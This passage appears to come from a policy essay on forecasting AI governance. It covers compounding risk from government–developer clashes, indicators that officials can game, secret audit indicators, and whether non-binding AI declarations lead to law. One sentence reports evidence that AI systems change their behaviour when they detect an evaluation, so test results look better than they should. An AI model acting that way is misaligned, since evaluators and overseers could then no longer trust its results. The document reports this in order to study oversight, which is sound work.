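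The forecasts of AI progress that were too slow mostly missed for the same reason, so dozens of them are little more evidence than a single large miss. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment by now. Institutions change through laws, budgets and appointments, so forecasting them is probably more like forecasting the economy than forecasting AI scores on mathematics tests. Base rates from politics may therefore be more reliable than base rates for AI progress.

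Institutional indicators still need adjusting, because faster AI progress creates more occasions for conflict. Suppose each serious clash between a government and an AI developer has a 2.7% chance of doing lasting damage to oversight, and the number of these clashes doubles every year.

| Clashes in the year | Chance of lasting damage that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 8 | 20% |

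The chance per clash stays the same, but after three years the yearly risk is seven times as high. A forecaster who kept using 2.7% a year would repeat the superforecasters' mistake, while one who decided that history no longer applies would have no basis for choosing between 20% and 80%. Forecasters can avoid both errors by counting clashes, as long as someone occasionally checks that the chance per clash isn't rising too.

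### When officials and companies know the indicators

People change their behaviour once they know what an observer counts. If the warning system counts published evaluations, a testing body can publish reports on harmless models. If it counts months without a permanent head, an administration can appoint a loyalist, and the indicator will improve even as the body becomes less independent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list evidence that AI systems can adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so the testing body's results may look better than they should.

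Some indicators are hard to fake. A report that embarrasses a large American company is better evidence of independence than five technical guides, because an official who wanted to protect the industry would have blocked it. The budget is also a fairly good indicator, since faking a generous one means spending the money.

Operators can also keep some indicators secret until the end of each year. They would give the hidden list to an auditor at the start of the year, so that they couldn't change it later, and publish it at the end. If the public indicators hold steady while the hidden ones decline, somebody is probably managing the public ones. Because the list is published, operators need new hidden indicators each year, which makes the alarm somewhat less comparable from year to year.

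### Warnings that nobody has to answer

An accurate warning can lose its force if no action follows. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* argues that each urgent international declaration on AI without enforcement makes the next one count for less. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, similar statements followed in Seoul and Paris, and 88 countries and organisations adopted another in New Delhi.

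This differs from the cry-wolf problem in weather warnings, where the worry is false alarms. Floridi's claim also has less evidence behind it, because he relies on an analogy with inflation and a reading of the historical record, and does not measure whether governments have become less attentive. Some declarations did lead to binding law. European data protection law grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks, and Floridi says the European Union's AI Act drew on earlier statements of principle, including one from an initiative he led.

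Floridi offers four signs that a non-binding text may be a step towards law:

- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- It prepares for a binding instrument on a stated timeline.
- It gives particular duties to identifiable people or bodies.
- It requires monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of the four is almost certainly a substitute for enforcement, and even one with all four may fail if political will collapses. The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies to join in September does poorly on monitoring because the administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. The testing framework can't be judged because it hasn't been published.

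An institutional alarm can use the same four signs. The operator could send a "Warn" about the testing centre to a named congressional committee, request a written answer within 60 days, and set a date for reviewing whether the warning still applies. It would publish the answers and list the warnings that got none. Congress could ignore the warnings, but the list would show whether they were going unanswered more often.
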